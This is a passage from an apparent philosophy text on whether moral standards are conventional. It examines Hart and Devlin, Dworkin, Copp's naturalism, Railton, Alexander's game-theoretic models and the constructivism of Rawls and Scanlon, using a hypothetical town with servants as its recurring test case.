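Guest (2014), in *Objectivity in Law and Morality*, presents the distinction between positive and critical morality as an argument against Devlin, who supposedly equated morality with public consensus. Cane (2006), in *Taking Law Seriously*, calls it a red herring because "the law should follow positive morality" is itself a claim of critical morality, so someone who makes it hasn't confused the two. Cane seems right, since Hart himself acknowledged that Devlin offered the third premise as a rational principle for judging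 any society, not as an English custom.

Hart objected that the principle is doubtful, because whether a society may take steps to preserve itself depends on what the steps are and what kind of society it is. If a society were mainly devoted to cruelly persecuting a minority, it might be morally better for it to disintegrate.

Ben's theory gives Elsa no standard for criticising what the majority approves of. A cohesion theory gives her one, because most people can approve of a rule that is slowly driving them apart.

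### Evidence or definition

Hart agreed that every society needs some shared morality, including rules that protect people from violence. But Devlin's argument also depended on the claim that departures from the accepted sexual morality could endanger society, and Hart thought Devlin had no evidence for it.

Hart suspected that Devlin was relying on a definition instead. If a society *is* the group of people who share a particular morality, then it ceases to exist as soon as that morality changes. This claim needs no evidence, but it also gives nobody a reason to worry. If the English came to accept divorce, for example, one society would by definition have replaced another, even though the same people were going about their lives as before. The second premise would be true only because "disintegrate" meant "change", while the third is plausible only if the danger is something like anarchy.

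Devlin replied in a footnote to the 1965 version that he had said deviations from shared morality and subversive acts are both capable of threatening society, not that every one of them does. He argued that the law therefore can't rule out dealing with either. He also compared a society to a game, which can't exist without rules. Changing the rules produces a new game only if the change is big enough.

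The comparison answers the charge that Devlin identified a society with its current morality. The word "capable" is more of a problem, because religious disputes and unpopular taxes are also capable of breaking up a society, and we would want to know how likely this was before imprisoning anyone. Elsewhere Devlin tried to describe the danger more precisely. He thought most people take their morality as a whole, so losing faith in one part weakens their belief in the rest. He also thought a society can't change its morality quickly and would go through a dangerous period with no common morality. Ten objects that people usually question only part of their morality at a time, and that Devlin gave no evidence that the parts are so closely connected.

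Hart returned to the question in *Social Solidarity and the Enforcement of Morality* (University of Chicago Law Review, 1967), which considers what evidence could support the claim that societies disintegrate without a common morality. Historians could examine collapsed societies to see whether a decline in their common morality came first and whether it caused the collapse. Hart expected this to be difficult, like drawing lessons from the fall of Rome, and findings about small tribal societies might not apply to industrial ones. Psychologists could instead investigate whether people who abandon the accepted sexual morality also become more violent or dishonest, or whether groups with different moralities cannot live together peacefully.

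In 1967, Parliament legalised private sex between men aged 21 or over in England and Wales. Attitudes have since changed greatly, and the country has not disintegrated. Devlin could reply that he never predicted it would. But if his theory predicts little about the effects of a particular change, it gives little reason to prevent that change.

Hart thought that defenders of the claim, when pressed for evidence, tend to fall back on what he called the conservative thesis, that the majority may protect its moral environment from change because it values that environment. Whether society would survive the change no longer matters, so the argument from cohesion has become an argument from popularity. Something similar happens if a society may suppress whatever it sincerely *believes* will destroy it, a suggestion Ten discusses and rejects. The masters could then silence Elsa without having to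 find out whether the town could survive without servants.

In the mid-1960s, most criminal law theorists thought Hart had clearly won his debate with Devlin. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, reports that well over half of the contributors to a 2013 journal issue on the debate thought Devlin had the better argument. Cane's sympathetic reading of Devlin suggests one reason for this change. Devlin was asking what lawmakers in a democracy should do when people disagree deeply about morality, and "leave it to the individual" is only one possible answer. But someone can agree with Devlin about this and still deny that social cohesion makes moral standards correct.

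### Dworkin's tests for a moral position

In 1966, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin agreed with Devlin that a community's morality should count, but thought Devlin was wrong about how to identify it. A juror's outrage doesn't necessarily express a moral position, and Guest describes several ways it can fail to.

- **No reasons:** a person who condemns homosexuality but can't say why hasn't taken a moral position.
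- **Prejudice:** it isn't enough to say that gay men are "sissies".
- **Factual error:** the emperor Justinian thought that homosexuality caused earthquakes.
- **Mere emotion:** "it makes me sick" invites the question of what is wrong with it.
- **Repetition:** someone who condemns an act only because a friend does is repeating the friend's view, not expressing a conviction of his own.

Devlin had partly anticipated this, saying it would be wrong to oppose reform out of disgust alone. But he also thought that society's moral judgements rest on common sense rather than reasoning, and that it would be undemocratic to let an educated elite overrule ordinary people. Dworkin's tests don't require an elite, since the reasons they ask for need not be abstract or philosophical, and a juror could apply the tests to himself.

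Many of the 900 would fail the tests. Some approve of the servitude because their parents did, and others because they wrongly believe that the servants would starve without it. But a master might sincerely believe that the servants owe the victors of a war their labour because their ancestors lost it. He has a reason of his own, and his history may be accurate, so he passes unless we classify his view as a prejudice. To do that, we would probably have to say what is wrong with the view, and we would then be relying on our own moral argument rather than on the test. The tests can show that a town has fewer moral convictions than a poll suggests, but they can't show that the remaining convictions are correct.

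Dworkin also distinguished a convention from a consensus, in which people hold the same conviction independently. Almost everyone thinks rape is wrong, and if asked why, they would mention the assault, the pain and the domination. Guest remarks that the last reason anyone would give is that everybody thinks it wrong. People would be almost as unlikely to say that rape is wrong because it weakens social solidarity, which is a difficulty for anyone who thinks this is what makes it wrong.

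### What makes a rule binding, and whether another would do

Standards that rest on cohesion are more objective than Ben's, since a whole society can be mistaken about what holds it together, but the facts about cohesion still depend partly on opinion. If abolishing the Sunday market would make half the town leave, the market does hold the town together, but only because people feel so strongly about it.

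This matters for step 3, the claim that a standard is merely conventional if its ground could have been different. A rule can promote cohesion because of what it requires, as the rule against random violence does. That rule isn't a convention in Lewis's sense, because it has no comparable alternative.

But a rule can also promote cohesion just because people share it. Devlin seems to have had this in mind, since he thought a morality's cohesive power depends on common acceptance rather than on the quality of its rules. England had adopted monogamy, but polygamy would presumably bind together a society that had adopted it. If sharing a rule is all that matters, another rule would have served about as well, and step 3 looks true. Devlin also thought that moving from one morality to another involves a dangerous period of transition, but this doesn't affect the point, because replacing a mere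 convention can be risky too, as it was when Sweden moved its traffic to the other side of the road.

Durkheim's account of crime has the same consequence. If a society needs something to condemn, and will find a replacement when the old crimes disappear, then what it condemns is to some extent interchangeable. A cohesion theorist who wants to resist step 3 should therefore rely on what rules require people to do rather than on the unifying effect of agreement. This limits the theory to a fairly small set of rules, probably close to the ones Hart thought every society needs, and it would have few implications for monogamy.

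### A stable and unjust town

Even the better version of the theory still favours keeping the town's 100 servants in servitude if freeing them would split the population. Racial segregation in the United States raises the same problem. Thomas asks whether Durkheim would really have said that the segregation laws served a moral function, or that enforcing them maintained solidarity.

Slavery lasted for centuries in many places, which counts against the defence that unjust societies are never stable for long. That defence also gives the wrong kind of reason for condemning injustice. Suppose a historian proved that servitude always leads to revolt within 200 years. The masters would learn that servitude is imprudent, but it is surely wrong because of what it does to the servants, who may all be dead before the revolt begins.

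Another reply is that the town isn't cohesive. The masters cooperate with one another, but the servants work out of fear, and fear can keep people together without making them a close-knit community, as in a prison. This reply is more convincing, and it would help if cohesion required everyone to cooperate willingly. But people can cooperate willingly for bad reasons. Clara, who grew up in servitude and doesn't care about being free, is happy to cooperate. If the other 99 servants felt as she does, the town would be cohesive in this stricter sense, and it is hard to believe that the servitude would then be fine.

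Ten finds a better view of stability in Mill, who thought that a lasting society needs education that restrains selfish impulses, loyalty to something its members treat as settled, and a feeling of common interest. Mill meant these as conditions for a stable society, not a good one. People can be loyal to outdated customs, but he thought they could also be loyal to principles of freedom and equality. Durkheim later took a similar view, that only a shared belief in individual rights could keep modern France united. If he was right, cohesion sometimes supports very good rules. But this depends on the society, and a theorist who prefers modern France to the town must have some standard other than cohesion for comparing them.

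The value of cohesion also needs a ground. When Czechoslovakia split into two countries in 1993, a society in some sense ended, but it ended peacefully and few people think anything terrible happened. We fear disintegration mostly because it can bring violence, hunger and the loss of people we rely on. If cohesion matters because it prevents these things, then human welfare is the more basic ground, and it counts against the servitude. If cohesion matters because everyone cares about it, then the ground is shared concern. The theorist can't justify a rule that societies ought to stay together by saying that the rule helps them do so, since this assumes that staying together is worthwhile.

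She could answer that every explanation stops somewhere and that hers stops at cohesion, though some theorists, such as David Copp, appeal to a wider set of social needs. Or she could say that for a standard to be correct is just for it to hold a society together, so the value of cohesion is a separate question. But then she has to accept that the rule permitting servitude is correct in the town, and she has given us little reason to care whether rules are correct in her sense.

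### Cohesion that everyone has reason to support

The most promising repair is to count only cohesion that all members have reason to support. The servants may have good reason to want the town to survive, since it feeds them and keeps out bandits, but no reason to support their own servitude. The theorist can then condemn the servitude and still say that morality is about living together.

Whether this works depends on what people are comparing. Suppose the town could in fact survive without servants, and each person's life goes as follows, where higher numbers are better.

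| Outcome | Each master | Each servant |
|---|---|---|
| The servitude continues | 10 | 3 |
| Everyone is free | 8 | 8 |
| The town breaks up | 2 | 2 |

If the alternative is that the town breaks up, all 1,000 people have reason to support a free town, but they also have reason to support servitude, because even the servants get 3 under it and only 2 if the town breaks up. If the choice is between a free town and servitude, neither arrangement is one that everyone has reason to support, because the servants have reason to reject servitude and the masters have a selfish reason to reject freedom.

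The theorist wants only the free town to pass. She could argue that the person with more at stake should have more influence, since a master would lose 2 units by the change while a servant would gain 5. She could also refuse to count reasons that come from wanting to dominate others. Both proposals are sensible, but they are moral premises about how to weigh people's interests, and nobody could derive them from facts about what holds a town together.

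A theorist who accepts one of them gives up the claim that cohesion alone makes standards correct, and with it some of the theory's simplicity. A sociologist can find out whether a rule keeps people together, but can't use the same methods to find out whose reasons ought to count. The theorist can still rightly say that a rule that would tear the town apart is usually a bad one, because nearly everything the townspeople care about depends on their being able to cooperate. She can also say that they may all be wrong about which rules would have that effect.

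## Naturalist replies: the standards a society needs

David Copp grounds moral standards in everything a society needs, not only cohesion, because a society can stay together and still leave some of its members hungry or afraid. People need to live in societies, but living together reliably produces conflict. Copp (2012) calls this the problem of sociality in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism*. A shared moral code eases the problem by making people more willing to cooperate, and some codes ease it more than others. If there is a fact about which code does this best, it resembles the fact about which kind of bracing keeps a wall standing on a fault line. Standards grounded in this way would be a counterexample to step 3 of the argument, which claims that a standard is merely conventional if its ground could have been different.

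### From standards to true claims

Copp starts with a schema for moral truth. The standard "Do not torture anyone!" is an imperative, so it is neither true nor false. People can subscribe to it, which involves being reluctant to torture and feeling guilty if they take part in it, but they can't believe it. They can believe that torture is wrong, and that belief can be true or false. Copp's *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?* connects the two as follows:

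- A moral claim is true if and only if a corresponding moral standard has the right status.

(This covers only claims that ascribe a moral property and imply nothing else. "Smith was wrong to steal Jones's car" also requires Smith to have stolen it.)

The schema doesn't specify what status a moral standard must have. Ben, who thinks the town's approval makes acts permissible, could accept the schema and say that the right status is popularity. A religious believer could say that it is having been commanded by God. For Copp, a moral standard has the right status if it belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs if people there generally subscribed to it. Copp calls this the society's ideal code, and holds that an act is wrong in a society if that code forbids it. Gampel, in a review of Copp's *Morality in a Natural World*, lists some of the needs Copp has in mind,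 including physical integrity, social harmony and peaceful relationships with neighbours.

To apply the theory to the town of 1,000, we compare how the town would fare if people generally accepted a code that permits the servitude with how it would fare if they accepted some other code. The 900 masters' present approval isn't part of the comparison, though it might make a better code harder to introduce.

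### From rational choice to needs

Copp's first version of the theory, in *Morality, Normativity, and Society* (1995), gave a different account of the status. A code was justified for a society if the society would be rational to choose it as its moral code over any other. The choice was hypothetical, so the society did not have to actually make it. Copp took a rational choice to be one that serves the chooser's needs and values, but he excluded the society's existing moral values. Otherwise, a town that valued servitude could have had a reason to choose a code that permits it.

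Copp thought explaining moral requirements by rational ones was an advantage, because he could build on a theory of rationality instead of explaining morality's authority from scratch. But claims about rationality are normative too, and his own schema applies to them.

1. Torture is wrong because the society would be rational to choose a code that forbids it.
2. That choice would be rational because it is rational to meet one's needs.
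3. By the schema, it is true that meeting one's needs is rational only if a corresponding standard of rationality has the right status.
4. If that status depends on a further standard, the further standard needs a status as well, and so on.

In 1995 Copp argued that this regress was harmless. David Braybrooke, following Richmond Campbell, later pointed out that Copp could avoid it by leaving out rational choice. Braybrooke considered Copp's theory a secular version of the natural law tradition, which he had traced from Thomas Aquinas through Hobbes, Locke, Hume and Rousseau. Copp was surprised by the comparison, but he took the advice. In the later version, a standard has the right status because it belongs to the code that would best enable the society to meet its needs. Copp still thinks that a society would be well advised to choose that code, but he no longer holds that this makes the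 code correct. In *Morality in a Natural World* (2007), he calls the earlier version constructivist and says he prefers the nonconstructivist one.

The change removes the regress, but someone can still ask why meeting a society's needs should give a code any authority. Copp answers that his account of what makes moral claims true already explains their authority, though he admits that this is a dogmatic way of putting it. He treats "Is it rational to be moral?" as a question about how moral and rational requirements are related. He thinks morality's authority doesn't depend on the answer, just as rationality's authority doesn't depend on whether moral people are always rational.

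This is a bit like the cohesion theorist's answer that every explanation stops somewhere. But Copp's explanation stops in a better place, because it is much easier to see why it matters that people are safe and can live well than why it matters that they stay together.

### Why a needed standard isn't a convention

Copp gives the example of a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although a code that permits it would serve the society's needs better. On his theory, birth control is permissible there, even if the members are unlikely to accept this soon. A reformer such as Elsa, the servant who argues publicly against the servitude, can likewise be right before she has persuaded anyone, because whether she is right doesn't depend on how many masters agree with her.

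Etiquette depends more directly on currency. On the simplest view, wearing a hat indoors is impolite just because people follow a rule against it. Copp thinks etiquette may also involve a general standard of politeness, which tells people to follow the local rules. This standard has authority because etiquette exists to make social life comfortable and pleasant, and following the local rules usually helps. Even so, the rule about hats that people have to follow depends on which one has caught on. If the town switched to keeping hats on indoors, taking one off might become rude. Random violence, however, would still be wrong even if the town came to accept it, because a code that allows it would serve the town's needs very badly.

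Copp therefore accepts step 2, that the grounds of moral standards could have been different, and in *Morality and Society* (1998) he accepts that moral truths are contingent. He can still reject step 3. A convention in David Lewis's sense requires an alternative that would serve about as well, and the rule against random violence has no such alternative, even though it depends on human needs.

Copp's theory leaves some room for convention, though. He mentions that several codes might be equally good for a society, but sets the complication aside. If two equally good codes differ only in who inherits a plot of land, convention can settle the choice between them. Step 3 may then be true of the inheritance rule, even though it is false of the rule against violence.

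Copp also thinks that wrongness is always relative to a society, and he compares it with weight, which is relative to a gravitational field. A person with a mass of 60 kilograms weighs about 590 newtons on Earth and about 220 on Mars, whatever anyone thinks. Similarly, an act can be wrong relative to one society's ideal code and not relative to another's. Copp believes that all societies have the same needs but different circumstances, so whether some rules belong to every society's ideal code is an empirical question. He thinks Braybrooke makes a plausible case that some do.

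### Whether the theory could permit terrible acts

Leist (1997), in *For Society – Against Morality?*, argued that moral philosophy should not put society at its centre. According to Copp, one of Leist's objections was that the theory has "nasty" implications. If a society were so strange that a code permitting people to torture innocent children to death would best meet its needs, the theory seems to imply that the torture would be right there.

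Swan (2004), in *Copping out on the Anything-Goes Objection*, explains Copp's reply, which is that the implication has two readings:

- **Narrow:** if a society needed a code that permits such torture, then morality would be such that the torture is right.
- **Wide:** morality is such that, if a society needed a code that permits such torture, the torture would be right.

The narrow reading follows from Copp's theory, but it is a claim about what makes standards correct. The wide reading is a moral claim, so by Copp's schema it is true only if the code we actually need permits torture in those strange circumstances. Copp thinks our code forbids torture in all circumstances, so the wide reading is false. He uses the term "moral necessity" for this kind of claim. Moral truths could have been different, but he thinks they are most likely morally necessary.

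Swan concludes that our moral convictions can conflict with the wide reading, which Copp rejects, but not with the narrow one, which isn't a moral claim. A critic might answer that the conviction was always about the narrow reading, and that nothing a society needed could make morality permit torturing children. Swan calls this "somewhat disingenuous" because the critic began by objecting on moral grounds and has ended up merely stating a different theory.

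Swan is too quick here. Someone who thinks that no social need could make such torture right is convinced of something about what can make acts right, and may be more confident of it than of any theory. Philosophers regularly reject definitions because they give the wrong answer in an imaginary case, and it is hard to see why definitions of rightness should be treated differently.

The reply also doesn't favour Copp's theory, because it can be used to defend too many others. Swan rejects Copp's theory and wants to use the reply to defend the view that God's commands make acts right or wrong. Ben could use it too, by fixing the standard to what his town actually approves of. The reply is much like the earlier proposal to fix the moral standard to our actual dispositions, except that it uses a society's actual needs instead.

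The reply also doesn't help when a terrible code would best meet an actual society's needs. If a code that permits the servitude really would serve the town best, then the servitude is permissible there, and distinguishing between readings doesn't change that. Copp's best defence is that a society can't meet its own needs unless it enables its members to meet theirs. The servants are members of the town, so a code that leaves them hungry or beaten is to that extent bad. A theorist who cares only about cohesion can't say this about a stable but unjust town. How much this defence helps depends on how Copp measures a society's needs.

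### Measuring a society's needs

Gampel assumes that Copp has in mind some quantitative measure of how well a code meets a society's needs. Suppose we score two codes for the town from 0 to 10.

| Need | Code that permits servitude | Code that forbids servitude |
|---|---|---|
| Physical integrity | 5 | 9 |
| Social harmony | 8 | 6 |
| Peace with neighbours | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 20 | 22 |

The code that forbids servitude wins 22 to 20. But if we count harmony three times, the code that permits servitude wins 36 to 34. A sociologist might be able to find out the scores, but it is less clear how she could determine how much weight to give each one.

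The 5 for physical integrity also depends on how we combine individual scores. Suppose that under servitude every master is perfectly safe and scores 10, while every servant scores 0. The average over all 1,000 people is 9, which gives the servitude code a total of 24, the highest of any code. If we use the score of the person who is worst off instead, physical integrity scores 0 and the total is 15. The choice between these two methods seems to be a moral one, and it determines whether the servitude is wrong.

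More fundamentally, Gampel questions whether such "laudatory features" count as a society's main needs at all. Tyrannies have lasted for centuries without much harmony or safety. If a need is something a society can't survive without, the list of needs is empirical but short, and the stable unjust town may satisfy it. Copp also writes of enabling people to live flourishing lives. That makes the list longer and the theory's verdicts more attractive, but "flourishing" sounds like a term of praise. In his 2012 article, he writes instead of the kinds of lives people want to have. Researchers could investigate that, although the lives the masters want include having servants.

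Copp can probably say what people need without making moral assumptions, which answers part of the objection. A vet can find out what a horse needs without taking a position on any moral question, although we also praise horses for being healthy. Food, sleep and safety seem to be human needs in the same sense. Copp has a harder time saying how much one person's unmet need should count against the comfort of nine others.

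### People outside the society

Copp thinks ordinary people can know right from wrong without knowing his theory. They learn their moral beliefs from their society, and he expects successful societies to teach mostly true ones, because societies cope better with their problems when their members' moral beliefs are true. Gampel objects that a society might thrive because its members have false moral beliefs, such as the belief that outsiders don't matter. Many societies seem to have prospered in this way. Copp would have to say either that such beliefs can be true or that they helped those societies less than it appears.

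Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, argues that his theory allows outsiders, animals and even features of the environment to have moral status that doesn't derive from anyone else's. But they have this status under his theory only if a code that grants it would serve the society best. For example, a town's need for peace gives it a good reason to respect a strong neighbour but a much weaker reason to respect a defenceless one.

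The society's boundary matters inside the town too. Suppose the 100 servants were captured last year from across the river. If they aren't yet members of the town, their needs count only as far as meeting them helps the 900. A theorist could say that anyone living under a town's power belongs to it. This seems fair, but the reason for drawing the boundary there is that leaving the servants out would be wrong.

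Even when the theory gives the right verdict, it can seem to give it for the wrong reason. The servitude is surely wrong because of what it does to the servants, but Copp's explanation refers to a code that would help the town. He could reply that what the servitude does to the servants explains why it falls under a standard in the ideal code, while the town's needs explain why that standard is correct. Copp's *Ethical Naturalism and the Problem of Normativity* (2024) examines a distinction between metaphysical and normative grounding that might help here. On this reply, a person can give a good reason for condemning the servitude without having heard of the ideal code. But Copp still has to accept that what happens to the servants would not make the servitude wrong if the town needed a different code.

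### Whether relativity concedes the point

A standard that holds only relative to a society can still be objective in one sense, as the comparison with weight shows, though many people would deny this. A society's ideal code doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the code, so claims about it are stance-independent in that sense.

But some people use "objective" to mean that moral truths could not have been otherwise. Kagan, in *Answering Moral Skepticism*, points out that if relativism is true, moral principles are contingent even if every actual society happens to share them. Anyone who thinks morality must include some necessary truths will say that the relativist isn't really offering a morality. Copp can appeal to his notion of moral necessity, but that means necessity by the standards we actually need, and people who needed other standards could call those necessary too.

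Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* argues that relativists can't just deny that there is a universal morality. To avoid nihilism, they must also show that what is wrong by Mbuti standards really is morally wrong for the Mbuti, much as a person who is tall by Mbuti standards really is tall for an Mbuti. A community's customs don't seem to make anything morally wrong for its members, since a report of what the Mbuti forbid is just ethnography. Copp is in a better position than Ben because the ideal code isn't a report of anyone's customs. Someone who learns that a rule would keep the town's people safe has learned something worth considering when deciding what to do.

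How much force this gives the code is less clear. According to Gampel, Copp distinguishes three grades of normativity:

- Generic normativity means that claims of some kind recommend or forbid things because of what they mean. Etiquette has this too.
- Motivational normativity means that any rational person who thinks she is morally required to do something will have some motivation to do it.
- Authoritative normativity means that morality gives people objective or overriding reasons.

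Copp claims only the generic grade of normativity for morality. In his 2012 article, he says that an act's wrongness is a moral reason against it, whatever the agent wants. But practical rationality has its own standard, which requires people to live by their own values. A master who values comfort above everything may therefore have a decisive moral reason to free his servants and a decisive practical reason to keep them. Many people who call morality objective want it to settle that conflict, and Copp doesn't think it automatically does.

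The comparison with weight is also less helpful when societies overlap. Suppose the town belongs to a province of 5,000 people, and the province's ideal code forbids servitude while the town's permits it. Physicists can add the Earth's and the Moon's gravitational pull on a person, but nobody has a similar rule for adding two moral codes. When two groups disagree about an act, Copp suggests looking to the needs of a society that includes both. That would favour the province, but the town's leaders might ask why the larger society takes priority.

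Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons updated the open-question argument to raise a related problem about what moral words mean. They imagined a Moral Twin Earth, where people use "wrong" much as we do, to judge and regulate behaviour, but where a different natural property guides their use of it. If "wrong" refers to whichever property guides its use, we and they are talking about different things. But it seems we could disagree with them about whether an act is wrong. Copp replied that both populations might intend "right" to refer to whatever is required by the code that best serves a society's needs. They would then mean the same thing and could disagree. Gampel objects that this makes Copp's theory true by virtue of what people mean, and he doubts that ordinary speakers have had the theory in mind all along.

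### Railton and everyone's interests

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, starts with individuals rather than societies. He imagines a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him feel worse, while water or clear soda would help. If he knew all this, he would want himself to choose a clear drink. So a clear drink is good for him whatever he now believes or wants, and he can discover this by trying one.

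Railton then extended the idea to everyone. What is right is roughly what people would rationally approve of if they had full and vivid information and counted the interests of everyone affected equally. Because this approval is hypothetical, a vote of 900 to 100 has no bearing on what is right. The interests of captives from across the river also count, because the servitude affects them whether or not they belong to the town.

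Railton also thought that rightness, defined in this way, helps to explain historical events. When a society neglects some people's interests, their discontent tends to put pressure on it to take those interests into account. A critic can reply that the explanation works just as well without moral terms, since the servants rebel because they are hungry and beaten. The pressure also depends on how much power people have. A hundred unarmed servants can't exert much, though their interests are no less important.

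The story about Lonnie doesn't show that anyone should count other people's interests equally. Railton could say that counting them equally is part of what makes a point of view moral. Many people would agree, but the master who cares only about himself can then say he isn't interested in that point of view.

Counting everyone's interests equally also isn't enough to condemn the servitude. Suppose again that each master's life goes from 10 to 8 when everyone is free, while each servant's goes from 3 to 8. The total falls from 9,300 to 8,000, so if counting interests equally means adding them up, the servitude is better. Railton's defenders could say that losing one's freedom is worse than supposed here, or that the worst off should get priority, though giving them priority goes beyond counting everyone equally.

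Copp groups Railton with the Cornell realists, who think moral facts give people reasons only because people normally care about how others are treated. Copp objects that sweetness would then be a normative property too, since people normally want sweet things. This is a fair criticism of Railton, but Copp's advantage is smaller than it looks. His theory explains how a moral claim can contain a requirement even for a master who doesn't care how others are treated, but it doesn't show that the master would be irrational to ignore that requirement.

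### A cooperation game

In *The Structural Evolution of Morality* (2007), J. McKenzie Alexander takes a third approach, using evolutionary game theory to study how moral behaviour could arise and last. He focuses mainly on cultural evolution, by which he means change in belief over time. People learn from one another, and more from friends than from strangers.

Suppose two neighbours can each help the other with the harvest or not. In the table, Anna's payoff comes first.

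| | Ben helps | Ben doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| Anna helps | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna doesn't help | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if Anna and Ben each do what is best for themselves, both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

Now imagine a large population in which people meet at random and gradually copy whichever behaviour pays better. A standard model of this process, called the replicator dynamics, assumes that

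rate of change of a behaviour's share = its share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

If a fraction *x* of the population helps, a helper's average payoff is 3*x*. A non-helper gets 4 from each helper and 1 from each non-helper, for an average of 4*x* + (1 − *x*), or 3*x* + 1. Non-helpers therefore always average 1 more than helpers (2.5 versus 1.5 when half the population helps), so helping declines and eventually disappears.

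The result can change if people don't meet at random. Suppose a fraction *r* of each person's meetings are with somebody who behaves the same way, and the rest are random. A helper then averages 3*r* + 3*x*(1 − *r*), and a non-helper averages 1 + 3*x*(1 − *r*). Helpers do better when 3*r* is greater than 1, so helping spreads if *r* is more than one third.

Alexander reaches a similar conclusion with much richer models. Veit (2019), in *Modeling Morality*, describes 20 of them, each combining one of five kinds of model with one of four topics: cooperation, trust, fairness and retribution. In some, people interact only with their neighbours or with others in a network, and in some they can change whom they interact with. Together, the models suggest that a society's structure strongly affects whether moral behaviour can survive there.

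The small harvest game helps to separate what such a model establishes from what it assumes.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Helping spreads if *r* is more than one third | Follows mathematically from the payoffs and the copying rule |
| The payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0 | Assumed here, though researchers could try to measure them |
| People copy whatever pays better | Assumed here, though psychologists could test it |
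| In this town, *r* is more than one third | Not part of the model, but observers could find out |
| People ought to help one another | Not part of the model, and no measurement of payoffs establishes it by itself |

The model also describes only behaviour. For Alexander, people conform to morality "thinly" if they do what it requires, and "thickly" if they also have suitable beliefs, intentions and desires. Someone who gives to the poor only to improve his reputation conforms thinly. Alexander accepts that explaining why people conform thickly takes psychology as well as game theory. He thinks people can't calculate the consequences of everything they do, so they rely on moral rules of thumb. Most people never consider poisoning a neighbour's noisy dog, for instance. In his view, these rules tend to serve a person's own interests over a lifetime.

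### Objective but relative

Alexander concludes that moral theories are "real and binding", although their content depends on people and on the structure of their society. He calls morality objective because there are facts about which principles are in people's long-term interest, and relative because those principles can differ between social structures.

Veit doesn't accept that this vindicates morality, because showing that people benefit from following a moral rule gives them a reason to follow it but doesn't show that the moral belief behind it is true. Veit also thinks that principles justified in this way are subjective, because they depend on what people want as well as on the structure of their society. They would be rules of thumb that work for most people most of the time, which isn't what people mean when they call morality objective.

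The first of these objections is the strongest. Everyone in a town might benefit from believing that a god punishes theft, but that wouldn't be evidence that the god exists. The claim about what people mean is less secure, since the survey by Pölzler and Wright suggests that many people don't think morality is independent of human attitudes. A claim can also depend on what people want without being a matter of opinion. Whether helping with the harvest serves Anna's long-term interest depends on her desires, but she can still be wrong about it.

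Alexander's view also does badly when some people have little to gain from cooperating with others. Suppose the masters take turns patrolling the town at night to catch runaways. Each master would rather sleep and let the others patrol, so this resembles the harvest game. If the masters mostly deal with one another, a norm of doing one's share could survive for generations, and it would serve their long-term interests, as Alexander's account requires. But the payoffs in that game are the masters' own, and including the servants' payoffs would not by itself give any master a reason to care about them.

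## Constructivist replies: agreement under ideal conditions

Constructivists think a moral standard is correct if suitable agents would accept it under conditions that the theory specifies, such as full information and freedom from threats. A norm of sharing the night patrols can last for generations because only the masters have to accept it, so constructivists would object that its survival depends on the wrong people's acceptance under the wrong conditions. The 900 didn't approve of the servitude under the conditions the theory specifies, so an actual majority can be wrong.

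The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on constructivism, revised in November 2025, describes the view as covering normative truths, including those about what people have reason to do and those about right and wrong. The imagined agreement grounds both kinds of truth rather than serving as evidence for them, because there is no earlier fact for the agents to find.

This makes step 2 of the argument harder to assess. A speech that changed the town's opinion wouldn't change what people would accept if they were informed and unafraid. But what they would accept could still have been different if it depends on human psychology or on the town's circumstances.

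### Rawls: choosing behind a veil of ignorance

John Rawls was concerned with disputes in which every side claims to have the only true view. If the masters and their opponents both say this about the servitude, each will accuse the other of being blind to the moral truth, and the discussion will stop there. According to the encyclopedia, Rawls thought people in this position need objectivity for a practical purpose, to agree on what to do although they value different things. *Kantian Constructivism in Moral Theory* (Rawls 1980) presents his theory of justice, first published in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as a constructivism inspired by Kant.

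1. Some people have to choose principles for their society's main institutions.
2. Each wants as much as possible of the things that help with almost any plan of life, such as liberties, opportunities and income.
3. A "veil of ignorance" hides who they are. They know how societies generally work, but not whether they will be rich or poor, what talents they will have, or what they will believe in.
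4. They all have to agree on the same principles.
5. The principles they would choose are the principles of justice.

Rawls compared the procedure to a series of fair bets. Nobody can say in advance how much money each gambler should end up with, but if the bets are fair, so is the result. So he didn't mean that the choosers are good at detecting justice.

Suppose again that a master's life scores 10 and a servant's 3 under servitude, while everyone scores 8 if all are free. The economist John Harsanyi had proposed a similar choice in which each person assumes an equal chance of being anybody. Such a chooser would expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 3, or 9.3, from servitude and 8 from freedom, so they would choose servitude. Rawls's veil also hides the odds, so his choosers can't assume that they will probably be masters. Rawls thought that people who choose once, for life, and might end up with something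 intolerable should pick the arrangement whose worst position is best. The worst position scores 3 under servitude and 8 under freedom, so they would choose freedom.

Harman's relativism allows Elsa to call the servitude unjust but doesn't explain what would make her right. Rawls can explain it, and his explanation doesn't depend on how many masters she has persuaded. But his theory is about institutions, so it gives little guidance on questions such as whether one neighbour may lie to another.

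### Scanlon: principles that no one could reasonably reject

T. M. Scanlon's version, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), does cover how neighbours treat each other. It has no veil of ignorance, so everyone knows who they are. Scanlon imagines people who know the relevant facts, and whom nobody forces to agree, looking for principles they can all accept. An act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles that none of them could reasonably reject.

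We can apply the test to the town by comparing a principle that permits the servitude with one that forbids it.

1. A servant objects to permitting it, because somebody else then decides where she lives, what she does all day and whether she eats.
2. A master objects to forbidding it, because he would then have to do his own work or pay for it.
3. The servant's objection is much stronger. She can reasonably reject the principle that permits the servitude, and he can't reasonably reject the one that forbids it.
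4. The servitude is therefore wrong.

Scanlon compares objections one person at a time, so 900 mild complaints don't combine into a serious one, and the number of masters makes no difference. Adding up everyone's gains and losses on the scale above would instead favour the servitude. Comparing objections one by one can be hard to accept in other cases. If a rescuer can save either one person from losing both legs or 500 people from losing one leg each, most of us would probably want her to save the 500.

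The conditions also answer some questions that were difficult for other theories. If the servants say they accept the arrangement only because they fear a beating, their agreement is forced and doesn't count. Clara, the servant who doesn't care about being free, doesn't weaken the case either, because Scanlon considers the reasons people in a given position typically have. A stubborn master who would refuse any change can't block agreement, since the test is what he could *reasonably* reject.

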